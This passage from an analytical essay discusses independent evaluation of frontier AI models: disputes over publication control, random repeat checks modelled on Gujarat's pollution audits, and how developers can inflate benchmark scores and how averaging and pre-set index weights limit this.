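Control over publication has been the main point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from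 new firms. OpenAI said it would redact only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

METR's November study, from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, shows how much depends on this.

The arrangements announced by October give evaluators better access but less independence than Gujarat's system. The developer still chooses the evaluator and can pay it, and none of the published plans includes random repeat checks. An industry fund could pay evaluators, and a government body or a lottery could assign them. A second team could then repeat a random 20% of the tests. If an evaluator misreported five of 50 tests, the second team would have a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those five. The developer would need to preserve the exact version of the model that was tested, since a later version might behave differently.

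Developers' concerns about trade secrets are harder to reconcile with this system. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In Gujarat, by contrast, some of the best evidence that incentives mattered came from auditors who worked under both systems at once. The Gujarat plants also had a regulator that could punish them, whereas the White House document is voluntary.

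Independence also doesn't improve a poor test. Alex Mallen, of the safety research group Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Even an honest AI evaluator may not know what to measure, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney.

### Using several indicators at once

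A developer can inflate one score more easily than ten. In the earlier model of gaming, a developer with a gaming ability of 2.5 adds 25 points to a single benchmark when the reward for each point is 10. If the reward depends instead on the average of ten benchmarks, an extra point on any one of them earns a reward of only 1, so the developer adds 2.5 points to each and the average rises by 2.5.

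How well averaging protects against gaming depends on the weights. If one of the ten benchmarks counts for 70% of the average, a developer who raises that score by 25 points raises the average by 17.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the developer has to game each benchmark separately. If one trick raises every score by 25 points, such as training on leaked questions that all ten share, the average also rises by 25 points.

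Weights can decide a ranking even when nobody games the scores. Suppose one model scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 85. The second model leads by 77.5 to 75 if both subjects count equally, but the first leads by 80 to 75 if coding counts twice as much. Neither weighting is wrong. A company that builds software might reasonably prefer to give coding more weight, and the developer of the first model might prefer the same weighting because it puts their model ahead.

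A developer can also choose among existing indices and quote whichever ranks its model first. Researchers limit this freedom by naming their index before they see the results. *Frontier Lag* named its index in a published plan for its study of 18,574 academic papers, then repeated the analysis with another index from Artificial Analysis. The second index covered only 55% of the papers, but the two main results that could be checked with it kept the same direction. A regulator could likewise set its indices and weights in advance, and treat a large disagreement between the indices as a reason to retest the model.
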